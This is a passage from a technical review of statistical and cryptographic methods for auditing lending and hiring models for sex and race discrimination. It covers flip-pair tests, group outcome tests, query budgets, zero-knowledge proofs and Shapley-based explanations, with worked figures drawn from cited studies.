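Suppose the true gap is six points and the limit is five, with a balanced sample of 400 and a balanced candidate set of 2,000. For δ = 5%, the square root is about 0.21, which is larger than the limit, so the bank can't reach the target. The most it can do is remove the gap entirely, which takes changing 60 of 2,000 answers (3%) instead of two of 400 (0.5%). With five check records, each with an 80% chance of going unnoticed by the bank, the chance of catching a changed answer rises from 2% to about 11%.

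The second formula gives a number of changes sufficient to pass, but it does not prove that fewer would fail. The extra protection comes from the safety margin, so it depends on how certain the bank wants to be.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three datasets, setting the permitted gap to half the true gap. They calculated the detection rates and did not test them against an actual opponent.

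| Data and protected attribute | Check records | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 10 | 20.3% | 36.9% |
| COMPAS, race | 50 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 50 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Social media posts, language | 50 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The rough doubling follows from the setup, because the bank has to hide half the gap in an ordinary audit, and the oblivious figure in all seven calculated cases is the number of changes that removes the whole gap. A limit closer to the true gap would give a larger improvement. The result in the last row is poor because the gap was under one point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the records.

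The main drawback is that the bank must run its model on the whole candidate set. Retrieval takes little time or data. A request to a 128 KiB table, which holds about a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, takes about a millisecond and 8 KiB of data. With an 8 GiB table, it takes 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB.

The protocol suits group outcome tests much better than interaction scores. It hides which entries the auditor reads, but the bank still sees every input in the candidate set, including any hybrids. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger option in which the auditor sends encrypted inputs and the model processes them without decrypting them. The bank would then see no queries, but this still takes too much computation for most audits.

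### Cryptographic proofs about a committed model

None of these checks proves that customers and the auditor get answers from the same model. Cryptography can prove this if the bank cooperates. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the bank cannot feasibly find different weights that match it. The bank can then issue zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the auditor that a statement about the committed model is true without disclosing anything else. If customers also receive a proof with each decision, the bank can't switch models after the audit without someone noticing.

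*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to explanations by having the bank prove that it computed a LIME explanation correctly from the committed model. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the artificial inputs used in the explanation, so neither side can choose them. To save work, the proof checks that the fitted linear model is the best one instead of repeating the fitting. For neural networks and standard LIME, the bank needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, the customer needed 0.12 seconds to verify it, and the proof took up 13 KB.

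ExpProof covers LIME rather than Shapley values. An auditor that computes its own Shapley interaction scores only needs the bank to provide a proof for each output, but a single score can take tens of thousands of queries, each requiring its own proof.

Other systems prove a fairness figure directly. *FairZK* (2025) derives bounds on a model's unfairness from its weights and aggregate information about the inputs, so it needs no test dataset. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. According to *Certified but Private* (2026), FairZK and a similar system called OATH scale better than the earlier FairProof but give weaker bounds. FairProof proves fairness around individual inputs, and the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

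Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a developer who knows the audit data in advance can produce a model that passes the audit with a valid proof but behaves differently on new data from the same source. One of their models scored over 99% accuracy in the audit and under 30% on fresh samples. Six of the nine published certification schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

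Luck and colleagues propose making the audit data independent of the model and its training data. The bank commits to its model before the auditor draws the records, and the auditor shouldn't reuse records the bank has seen. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes under this protocol also has the audited property on the underlying population, up to a small error.

For interaction scores, a commitment leaves one of the original risks in place. It proves that the same model answers everyone, but that model can still treat hybrids differently from real applicants. An auditor can avoid this problem with fresh real records but not with fresh hybrids.

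### Which assumption each safeguard removes

| Safeguard | Assumption it removes or weakens | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the background data | The bank's sample is representative | The outputs are truthful |
| Computing the scores | The bank's scores are genuine | The outputs are truthful |
| Fixing the settings in advance | Nobody chose the explanation for its result | The model's answers to hybrids reflect how it treats customers |
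| Repeating the audit with new records | The model has not changed since the last audit | The bank answers the auditor as it answers customers |
| Anomaly checks | The model treats hybrids like similar real records | Any dishonest answers are frequent enough to stand out |
| Realistic replacement values | The model does not single out unusual queries | The remaining differences from real records are too small to recognize |
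| Oblivious retrieval | The bank does not know which records count | The answers for the candidate set come from the deployed model |
| Check records with known answers | The audit answers match the public service | The bank cannot pick out the check records |
| A commitment, with a proof for every output | The same model answers auditors and customers | That model treats hybrids like real applications |
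| Drawing audit data after the commitment | The bank did not prepare the model for these records | The records represent the bank's customers |

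## Testing dependence directly: changed inputs and group outcomes

An auditor can find out whether a model uses the sex field by changing that field and checking whether the output changes. This doesn't require calculating any scores. The auditor can also compare the model's outputs for real women and real men to find out whether the two groups fare differently, whatever the reason. A model can pass either test and fail the other.

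### The flip-pair test

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the population of records, such as last year's applicants, and write the choice into the audit plan.
2. Draw records from it at random.
3. Copy each record and change only the protected attribute. For race, make one copy for each of the other categories.
4. Submit the originals and the copies in random order, so that two nearly identical applications don't arrive together.
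5. Count the responsive pairs and keep a copy of each one.
6. Report the population, the count, and an upper bound on the share of responsive pairs.

The random order gives only limited protection, because a bank that stores every query could recognize the second member of a pair and repeat its answer to the first. The model would then appear to ignore sex.

To work out how many pairs to draw, suppose a share s of all pairs is responsive. One random pair shows no difference with probability 1 − s, so n independent pairs all show no difference with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. If the auditor wants a 95% chance of finding a responsive pair whenever the share is at least ε, then

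(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 pairs, or 598 queries.

| Responsive share to detect | Pairs at 95% confidence | Queries | Pairs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 118 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 4,603 |

The same formula gives the upper bound to report when no tested pair shows a difference. Solving (1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05 for s gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is just under 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. After testing 1,000 pairs and finding no difference, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of pairs in that population are responsive. The bound does not depend on the number of features or the size of the population.

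Yadav and colleagues use this test as their baseline because it works for any kind of model. They ran it on decision trees that used sex and recorded the number of queries needed to find the first responsive pair, averaged over 1,000 runs. The averages ranged from 160 to 299 on census income data and from 176 to 905 on credit card default data. The credit tree that took 905 queries tested sex at 20 nodes, while the one that took 176 tested it at only three. A model can therefore use sex in many places and still rarely respond to it. An average of 905 queries implies a responsive share of about 0.1% or 0.2%, depending on whether the figure counts pairs or single inputs. In either case, a test with 299 pairs would miss the dependence more than half the time.

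One responsive pair proves dependence, and the auditor can use the remaining pairs to estimate how common it is. If four of 1,000 pairs respond, an exact 95% confidence interval for the share that respond is 0.1% to 1.0%.

### When the output is a number

If the model returns a default risk, counting responsive pairs gives a difference of 0.01 points the same weight as one of 30 points. The auditor should also record the size of each change, but positive and negative changes can cancel out when averaged. Suppose a model adds 10 points for married women and subtracts 10 for single women, and half the records are for married people. The average change is zero, even though every flip pair is responsive and the average absolute change is 10 points.

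Raskutti and colleagues avoid this cancellation by measuring a feature's relevance as the largest absolute change over all pairs. An auditor cannot determine the largest change from a random sample, but can estimate an upper limit on how often changes larger than any in the sample occur. If the largest change among 299 random pairs is 4 points, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of all pairs have a larger change. If more than 1% did, a random sample of 299 would include at least one of them at least 95% of the time.

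The average absolute change lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 pairs, or 1,476 queries, to estimate it to within 5 points. Estimating the average signed change to the same precision takes four times as many pairs because signed changes range from −1 to 1. The signed average is still worth reporting because it shows which sex the model favors overall.

### The group outcome test

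For the second test, the auditor leaves the records unchanged. The auditor needs a random sample of real applicants, the model's output for each one, and each person's group. If the auditor trusts the bank's log of past decisions, there is no need to query the model.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model approves 620 of the men and 550 of the women. The gap is 7 points. Its standard error is

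√(0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45/1,000) ≈ 0.022

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 11.3. This is good evidence that the approval rates differ. But if a regulator allows a gap of up to 5 points, we can't tell from this sample whether the bank complies. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 18,600 people of each sex.

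A version called equal opportunity compares only people with a good true outcome, such as those who repaid a loan. The auditor then needs to know who repaid, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Some laws require a test of this kind. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for disparate impact on the race, ethnicity and sex categories that employers report to the federal government. According to Workforce Bulletin's *New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Publishes FAQs*, the city does not specifically require statistical significance, so an audit could presumably report a 7-point gap without mentioning that the true figure might be 3 or 11. In US lending, the federal credit regulator has retreated from disparate impact, but claims based on group gaps remain available for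 mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws are unaffected, according to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

### What changes when the auditor has to guess the groups

New York City doesn't allow auditors who lack records of race or sex to infer them from names or addresses. According to Workforce Bulletin, these auditors can use other employers' historical data or test data instead.

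Suppose the true approval rates are 62% for men and 55% for women, and one in ten people in each inferred group belongs to the other sex. If these mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions, the inferred groups have approval rates of 61.3% and 55.7%. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 5.6. In general, the auditor sees the true gap multiplied by

1 − (share of mislabeled people in one group) − (share in the other)

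If the auditor knows the error rates, it can divide 5.6 by 0.8 to recover the 7 points. It also has to divide the margin of error by 0.8, which makes the margin 25% wider.

This correction fails if the mistakes are related to the decisions. Suppose the auditor infers race from neighborhood, and the model decides by neighborhood alone. It approves 62% of applicants in one area and 55% in another of equal size. The areas have different majority racial groups, and 90% of each area's applicants belong to its majority group. The true gap between the two racial groups is 5.6 percentage points, but the auditor measures 7 because the inferred groups are the two areas. Dividing by 0.8 would raise the estimate to 8.75, further from the true gap.

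Without any assumption about who is mislabeled, an auditor can conclude very little from the test. If 100 men and 100 women in the 2,000-person sample are labeled as the other sex, a measured gap of 7 points is compatible with a true gap anywhere from 27 points in favor of men to 13 points in favor of women. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) notes that existing work on inferred attributes either assumes perfect proxies or studies noise in estimation tasks. An auditor who must rely on inferred labels should check them against a subsample of people who have stated their race or sex, and compare the error rates for approved and refused applicants.

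### Stopping early

An auditor who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every query, and stops as soon as it looks decisive, will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) propose a test designed for repeated checking. The auditor queries the records in random order. After each answer, the auditor finds the best-fitting explanation with a fairness gap within the permitted tolerance and the best-fitting one with a gap outside it, then calculates the ratio of how well the two fit the data. The auditor stops when this ratio crosses an upper or lower boundary, or when the query budget runs out.

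When a model's gap was close to the tolerance, the audit often ended without a verdict. Testing equal opportunity also took many more samples than comparing approval rates, partly because fewer records qualify. Using the model's scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions sometimes saved many queries, but helped little near the tolerance. It also changed what the audit measured, since two groups can have the same average score and different approval rates. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat their stopping boundaries as practical settings and don't claim exact error guarantees, so a regulator who needs a guaranteed error rate would need another method.

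### Choosing which records to query

Random sampling uses many queries on people whose outcomes the auditor could have guessed. Active methods are meant to avoid this. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) began the theory of these methods for demographic parity. The auditor starts with a set of candidate models, repeatedly queries a record on which the remaining candidates give different outputs, and discards those that don't match the bank's model's output. The auditor can stop once all the remaining candidates have the same demographic parity gap, even without knowing which one is the bank's model.

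For large language models, the set of candidates is too big to handle this way. The method in *Audit Me If You Can* instead trains two small stand-in models that match the answers so far, one with the largest gap it can find and the other with the smallest. It then queries the texts on which the two models disagree most. The table shows how many queries were needed to estimate a gap in ranking accuracy to within a given error.

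| Audited model | Permitted error | Active method | Random sampling balanced by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier with a deliberately added gap of about 0.14 | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, matching biographies to occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, same task | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The last row means little because the true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who made no queries and answered "zero" would also have been within 0.05. On GPT-4.1-mini, the active method did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries, probably because the stand-ins were so unlike the model. The paper warns against treating the interval between the two stand-ins as a guarantee when they are this unlike the model.

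Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to learn only the differences between groups. The auditor submits one person from each group, and the bank returns only the difference between their outputs. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, the answer is −1, 0 or +1. The average of these answers is the gap in approval rates, however the auditor pairs people, as long as each person is drawn at random from their own group. The bank reveals less about its model because an answer of 0 doesn't show whether it approved both people or refused both.

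The algorithm, k-ALeBi, keeps a set of candidate "bias probes", functions that predict the difference for any combination of people. It draws a combination at random, queries it only if the remaining candidates predict different answers, and removes the candidates that were wrong. At the end, it picks any remaining candidate and calculates the gap from it.

If a candidate differs from a reference candidate on only one combination, the only way to rule it out is to query that combination. The number of queries needed therefore depends on how many combinations have such a candidate. Ajarra and Basu call the largest possible number of these combinations the multi-star number, and prove that active learning of the probes is possible only if this number is finite.

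Tests of the algorithm used COMPAS, German credit records and student records, with linear models, random forests and neural networks. After 1,000 queries, the algorithm generally had a much smaller error than direct sampling or reconstructing the whole model, although reconstruction could reach almost zero error when it identified the exact model among the candidates. For a linear model on COMPAS, the algorithm's error was 0.002 percentage points, compared with 0.005 for Yan and Zhang's method, and both are far smaller than any audit would need.

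They also tested a version for dishonest developers, which queries several similar combinations and takes the most common answer. When each answer had a 40% chance of being false, this version's error on COMPAS rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 points, while the error from reconstruction rose from zero to 7.4. However, the theory assumes that the developer falsifies each answer with a probability below one-half and that similar combinations usually have the same true answer. A bank that consistently answers from a different model violates the first assumption.

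The probes can also show where a gap is concentrated. On COMPAS, the largest differences involved non-white defendants with several prior arrests. Ajarra and Basu caution that these profiles do not measure the causal effect of a feature on the model.

Developers' explanations can also speed up flip tests. For the decision trees described earlier, Yadav and colleagues needed an average of only 9 to 54 queries when the developer also returned the path each input took through the tree. This method requires the developer to be honest. They calculate that checking another kind of explanation, which describes a region where the model's answer stays the same, can take more samples than testing random flip pairs.

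All these reductions in the number of queries depend on assumptions about the kind of model the bank might have. Verma and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for sufficiently flexible models, no strategy can beat uniform random sampling.

### Models that pass one test and fail the other

The table shows the results of both tests on four models from the lending examples, using real applicants as the population. The group outcome test here compares average estimates.

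| Model | Flip-pair test | Group outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 points for married women and subtracts 10 for single women, with half of each sex married | Every pair responds | No gap |
| Ignores the sex field and uses the applicant's title | No pair responds | Largest possible gap |
| 30% for women in the lowest income band who took maternity leave, 10% for everyone else | 1% of pairs respond | Gap of 0.4 points |
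| 30% for anyone in the lowest income band who took maternity leave, 10% for everyone else | No pair responds | Gap of 0.4 points |

The flip test finds nothing in the second model because the information about sex comes from the applicant's title. If the application form had no sex field, the auditor could not run the test but could change a proxy instead. Yadav and colleagues suggest testing zip code when race is not an input, but a responsive pair then proves only that the model uses zip code, not that it uses zip code as a substitute for race.

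Researchers face the same difficulty with human decision-makers, who see a résumé with no field for race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2004 experiment in which researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. The names signaled race, and the rest of the résumé stayed the same. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

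In the third model, every responsive pair includes a man who took maternity leave, so an auditor who discards implausible records will find none. It is better to keep these pairs and report them separately, because they prove that the sex field affects the output. The bank can then argue about whether the comparison is fair.

The group outcome test has the opposite weakness. The third and fourth models have the same gap, but only one of them uses the sex field. A gap can also come from differences that the decision-maker did not create. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts the standard example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but individual departments admitted women at about the same rate as men, or sometimes a slightly higher one. Women had applied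 more often to departments with many applicants for each place. The comparison by department explains the gap, but it doesn't settle whether the university should have had so few places in the subjects women chose.

### Can race or sex be changed on its own?

The flip test follows a familiar legal idea. In a 2020 employment case quoted by Mossé and colleagues, the US Supreme Court said the test for causation is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Some philosophers and legal scholars argue that nobody can do this with race or sex.

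*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) links a version of the objection from statistics to Paul Holland's 1986 maxim "no causation without manipulation" and to a 1979 text on experimental design by Cook and Campbell. An experimenter can assign a drug but not a person's race, so on this view race has no well-defined causal effect. The epidemiologists VanderWeele and Robinson proposed asking instead about things that could be changed, such as education or socioeconomic status.

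Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a deeper objection, which would remain even if a person's sex could be changed at will. A causal model treats sex as a trait that produces effects, such as choice of department, and assumes that one can change the trait while leaving everything else in place. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, so holding them fixed while changing "sex" removes much of what makes sex discrimination wrong. Mossé and colleagues illustrate the problem with a résumé that lists Howard University, a historically Black institution. If the auditor changes the applicant's race to white, the line about Howard stays the same but means something different to the employer. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise similar doubts about asking what a model would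 have predicted had a person been of another race.

Some researchers reply by studying the decision-maker's perception of race, or signals of race such as names, since an experimenter can vary both. Others treat race as a bundle of traits and vary one at a time. Mossé and colleagues think these proposals avoid the problem by studying something other than race itself. They compare race to a color. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is red, though nothing can be red without being some particular shade. In the same way, they argue, race can cause worse treatment even though any change in race requires a change in the traits that make it up. The researcher must say which traits those are, and others can then dispute the choice on factual or moral grounds.

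*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt 2026) rejects an assumption both sides had shared, that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. It defines a family of effects, ranging from those where the other traits have the same distribution for both races to those where the traits vary with race as they do in society. All of these are causal effects on the decision-maker, and the same randomized experiment can estimate any of them. The choice of effect can decide the result. In a reanalysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters favored a Hispanic candidate when associated traits varied with ethnicity, but showed no detectable preference when everything else was equal. In response to the worry about strange combinations, Leavitt argues that a record pairing one race with traits typical of another is "atypical, not ill-defined", because membership in a racial category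 rests on descent, not on those traits.

Part of this dispute does not apply to software audits, because the sex field is a separate input that the auditor can change alone. But the objection does rule out inferring "the model does not discriminate by sex" from "the field has no effect". The fourth model in the table ignores the field and still gives worse estimates to some women because they took maternity leave, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably not regard as separate from their sex.

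Leavitt's two extremes also match the two tests. The average change across flip pairs is the effect with all else equal. The gap in average outputs between the groups is the effect when the other traits vary as they do among the bank's applicants. An auditor can also run tests between these extremes by changing several fields at once, such as sex, title and maternity leave, while keeping income fixed. The result would depend on which fields the auditor treats as part of being a woman, so a list of those fields, with reasons, belongs in the audit plan before the first query.

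## Scores and direct tests compared at the same query budget

Suppose the bank allows 10,000 queries. The table shows what the auditor can learn with 95% confidence from each way of using them.

| Use of 10,000 queries | What the auditor learns | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 four-query samples | One interaction score for one applicant | Within 10.9 points |
| 5,000 two-query samples | One Shapley value for one applicant | Within 3.8 points |
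| 5,000 flip pairs, none responsive | Share of responsive pairs in the population | At most 0.06% |
| 5,000 flip pairs | Average absolute change when sex changes | Within 1.9 points |
| 5,000 women and 5,000 men | Gap in approval rates | Within 1.9 points |

The last margin assumes approval rates near 62% and 55%. The other figures hold for any model with outputs between 0 and 1.

The two direct tests can share queries, because half of the inputs in a flip-pair test are unchanged applications from real people. If those 5,000 people are half women and half men, the outputs for their applications also give the gap in approval rates to within 2.7 points, without extra queries.

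Interaction scores need more queries than direct tests to show dependence. For the model that gives married women a 50% chance of default and everyone else 10%, a married woman's interaction between sex and marital status was 10 points with the four-record background, so a margin of 10.9 points would not rule out zero. With flip pairs, the auditor would probably have proof of dependence within a few queries, because the model's output differs between the two records in every married person's pair.

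The worst-case margin overstates the score's likely error in this example, though. A four-query sample gives 40 points a quarter of the time and zero otherwise, and the usual formula based on that spread gives a margin of 0.7 points. The auditor would then have a precise score, but for only one applicant and one pair of features. In a 20-feature model, dividing the budget among all 19 pairs that include sex leaves 131 samples for each, and the worst-case margin, corrected for 19 comparisons, is 64 points.

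### The flip pairs inside a score

Each four-query sample contains two flip pairs, one with the applicant's value of the other feature and one with the background record's value. The sample's result is the change in output across the first pair minus the change across the second. If the model adds 20 points for every woman, both changes are 20 and the result is always zero. An auditor who saved only that result would correctly report no interaction but lose thousands of proofs that the model uses sex. The auditor should therefore keep the model's output for every query.

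However, these pairs are a poor substitute for a planned flip test. Records of the applicant's own sex waste queries too, so the auditor should draw only records of the opposite sex. Even then, if a record shares her value of the other feature, the two pairs are identical.

The two pairs in each sample are not independent, since they share a coalition and a record. The safe approach is to count a sample as responsive if either of its pairs responds. If none of the 2,500 samples is responsive, the share of responsive pairs is at most 0.12%, twice the bound that 5,000 independent pairs would give.

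That bound also covers a different population, because most of the pairs are hybrids built around one applicant. With ten features, the coalition is empty in one sample out of nine, and one of the two pairs then consists of a real person's application and a copy with only the sex changed. That gives about 278 such pairs, all from people of the opposite sex to the applicant. If the model's output changes in none of them, the bound for that group is 1.1%, about 18 times the 0.06% bound from a planned test.

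Direct test results are more reusable than interaction scores. After testing 5,000 flip pairs, the auditor can sort them by marital status and compare the average changes. In the model that penalizes married women, the change from man to woman averages 40 points among married people and zero among single people. The difference is the full 40-point penalty, which the interaction score of 10 understated. With 2,500 pairs in each group, the worst-case margin for this difference is 7.7 points, and the auditor can repeat the sorting for every other field without another query.

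But sorting can point to the wrong feature. If married applicants are mostly older and the model penalizes older women, marital status will appear to matter. Computing an interaction score involves changing marital status while holding age fixed, so it can separate their effects.

### When truthful explanations save queries

A developer's own explanations can sometimes greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Yadav and colleagues showed that one truthful counterfactual is enough to audit a linear classifier, and that an auditor needs far fewer queries for a decision tree when shown the path each input takes.

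If sex appears on the path, the auditor stops. Otherwise, it picks a random test on the path, changes the tested feature so that the input takes the other branch, and queries again. If the changed input would follow a path the auditor has already seen, it starts from a new random input. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree, but the average numbers were far lower.

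| Data and tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that test sex | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Census income, 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit card default, 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit card default, 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

Random testing stops when an output changes, while the path method stops when it reaches a split on sex. A tree can split on sex and return the same output on both branches, so an auditor who finds sex on a path should still look for a responsive pair.

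The savings also depend on a truthful developer and a known type of model. None of these explanations uses Shapley scores. To guard against answers from a different model, Yadav and colleagues suggest that the developer give the model to a trusted third party, who would answer instead.

A developer might also give true outputs but false explanations. An auditor can confirm with one query that a counterfactual gets the opposite decision, but must also search for a closer input that also gets it. That search can be computationally hard for some types of model.

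An anchor is a region around an input in which, according to the developer, at least a stated share of cases get the same decision. Typical anchors more than halved the queries needed to learn a linear model on the census data, but the least helpful truthful anchors give the auditor no information beyond the decision itself. Checking an anchor can also take more queries than auditing without it. The auditor needs 18,445 samples from the region to verify the stated share within one percentage point at 95% confidence, compared with 598 queries for a flip-pair test that can detect a responsive share of 1%. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend random testing when the developer is likely to lie.

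### An experiment on SHAP and direct queries

In 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether their theorem about random guessing also described ordinary trained models. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and abalone age) and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test examples.

They asked whether raising or lowering a numerical feature, or a sampled pixel in the images, would give a higher output on average, and whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of comparable changes. To find the true answers, they made 20 copies of each example, moved the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the model on the copies.

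Answers to the same questions based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients, two methods whose explanation scores add up to the prediction gap, were close to random guessing in almost every test. Three methods that use only the area around the example, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The SHAP explanations also took far more model evaluations than the direct queries. For the tabular data, each SHAP explanation averaged over 100 background records and 500 coalitions, which can take up to 50,000 evaluations. Answering the first question directly took 20 evaluations per feature, or 200 for ten features. The experiment is better evidence about the number of evaluations needed than about the accuracy of direct queries, because it used the direct answer as the correct one.

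Direct testing takes many more queries when many features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, and ask whether changes of up to 5% in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five queries give a better than 90% chance of finding such an effect for one feature. Doing the same for ten features changed jointly takes about 20,000 queries, twice the auditor's budget.

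These results apply less directly to sex or race because the tabular tests left out categorical features. Bilodeau and colleagues also did not test interaction scores. For a yes-or-no attribute, an auditor can use two queries, one for each value, to see how the attribute changes the model's output for one applicant.

Later work has developed the theory instead of repeating the experiment. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation as informative only if it rules out model behavior that the prediction alone leaves possible. By that standard, gradients are uninformative for models whose output changes in steps, such as decision trees, although gradients were among the better methods in some of the 2022 tests.

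### Comparing groups by their explanations

Mougan and colleagues built the Equal Treatment Inspector to compare Shapley values across whole groups rather than explain one applicant. The auditor computes Shapley values for many people, leaves out those of the protected attribute itself, and trains a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from the rest. The auditor then tests the inspector on new people.

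The result is an AUC, the probability that the inspector ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A statistical test then shows whether the AUC is higher than chance would explain.

Mougan and colleagues define equal treatment as the Shapley values having the same joint distribution in every group. This implies equal outcomes, because each prediction is a constant plus the sum of its Shapley values. The converse does not hold, because a model might raise women's predictions for short job tenure and men's for high debts, giving both groups the same predictions for different reasons.

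Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), compared the inspector with the same kind of test on the predictions alone. It used four US census tasks, with nine pairs of racial groups in each. The table shows one comparison from each task.

| Task | Groups | AUC from Shapley values | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
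| Income | White and Other | 0.734 | 0.675 |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

The Shapley values gave a higher AUC than the predictions in all 36 comparisons. In 16 of them, the AUC from predictions was below 0.55, which Mougan Navarro counts as no violation of demographic parity.

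These are not 16 cases of hidden discrimination. If a model uses education and two groups differ in education, their Shapley values for education will differ too, even if the model applies the same rule to everyone. A model could therefore fail this test without any responsive flip pairs. The inspector also uses a number for every feature, while the outcome test uses only one per person, so the inspector's higher AUC is unsurprising.

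The inspector has a clearer advantage over a test on the raw inputs. In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues included a feature that was correlated with group membership but that the model did not use. A test on the inputs gave a false positive, while the inspector's AUC stayed near 0.5. On the census income data, the inspector also identified education as a strong source of the difference between groups and hours worked as a weaker one.

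This would be hard with 10,000 queries. For a model with ten features, exact Shapley values take 1,024 queries per person, even with a single baseline, so the budget covers nine people. In at least some experiments, Mougan and colleagues used TreeExplainer, which calculates Shapley values from the structure of the trees and so needs more than black-box access.

### Breaking down a group gap

A narrower use of Shapley values is to explain a gap that an outcome test has already found. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues did this with census income data on 48,842 people. They trained a model on age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status, and compared how often it correctly identified people earning more than $50,000 among men and among women.

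Amri-Jouidel and colleagues' method has two stages. The first treats men and women as the players and divides the model's success rate between them. For two groups, the difference between their Shapley values is just the gap in success rates, measured relative to a random classifier. They acknowledge that the test for this stage is a standard comparison of two proportions. The gap was 24 percentage points in favor of men, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 28.

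The second stage divides that gap among the features. The table converts the results to percentage points. The Equal Surplus value, an alternative to the Shapley value, gives each feature its separate effect and shares the remainder equally.

| Feature | Shapley value | Equal Surplus value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +22 | +41 |
| Weekly hours | +14 | +11 |
| Years of education | +3 | −8 |
| Marital status | −15 | −20 |
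| Total gap | 24 | 24 |

Marital status narrowed the gap under both methods, so removing it from the model might leave women worse off. The effect of education changed sign between the methods, but neither estimate was statistically significant. The age effect was nearly twice as large under one method as under the other, so an auditor would need to choose the method in advance. The method also drops absent features, which an outside auditor who can't retrain the model would have to replace with background values.

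### The case for starting with explanations

Some audits should start with explanations. If a regulator knows that the bank uses a decision tree and can compel the bank to report its paths truthfully, the audit takes 11 queries instead of 248. Explanations also help when the auditor does not know which combination of fields to examine.

*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* makes the stronger claim that anyone who accepts a few conditions for dividing up credit must measure fairness with Shapley-based importance. It cites Crenshaw's account of a lawsuit by Black women that failed because the employer had hired women, though those women were white. An outcome test for sex alone could repeat that mistake, while an interaction score for race and sex could reveal the discrimination. But a flip test could catch the same pattern in a hiring model even if the auditor weren't looking for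 it, because changing only the sex on Black women's applications would change some decisions.

A scoring run and a direct test can both cover every feature with the same number of queries. With 20 features, an auditor can compute scores by starting from a background record and switching to the applicant's values one at a time. This takes 21 queries and gives one estimate of each feature's contribution. The auditor can also use 21 queries to test the features directly, by comparing one real application with 20 copies that each have a different feature changed.

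### An order of work

In most black-box audits, direct tests should come first because their results determine the verdict. Auditors can then use scores to help find where an effect arises and which features it involves, and use fresh flip pairs to confirm these possible findings.

Suppose a model with ten features adds 20 points for women who are self-employed and have a co-signer. One applicant in 1,000 is self-employed with a co-signer. An auditor with 10,000 queries could proceed as follows:

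1. Test 3,000 random flip pairs. There is a 95% chance that at least one responds, and three would respond on average. One is enough to prove that the model uses sex. If none responds, the auditor should keep going to 5,000 pairs and report the bound of 0.06%.
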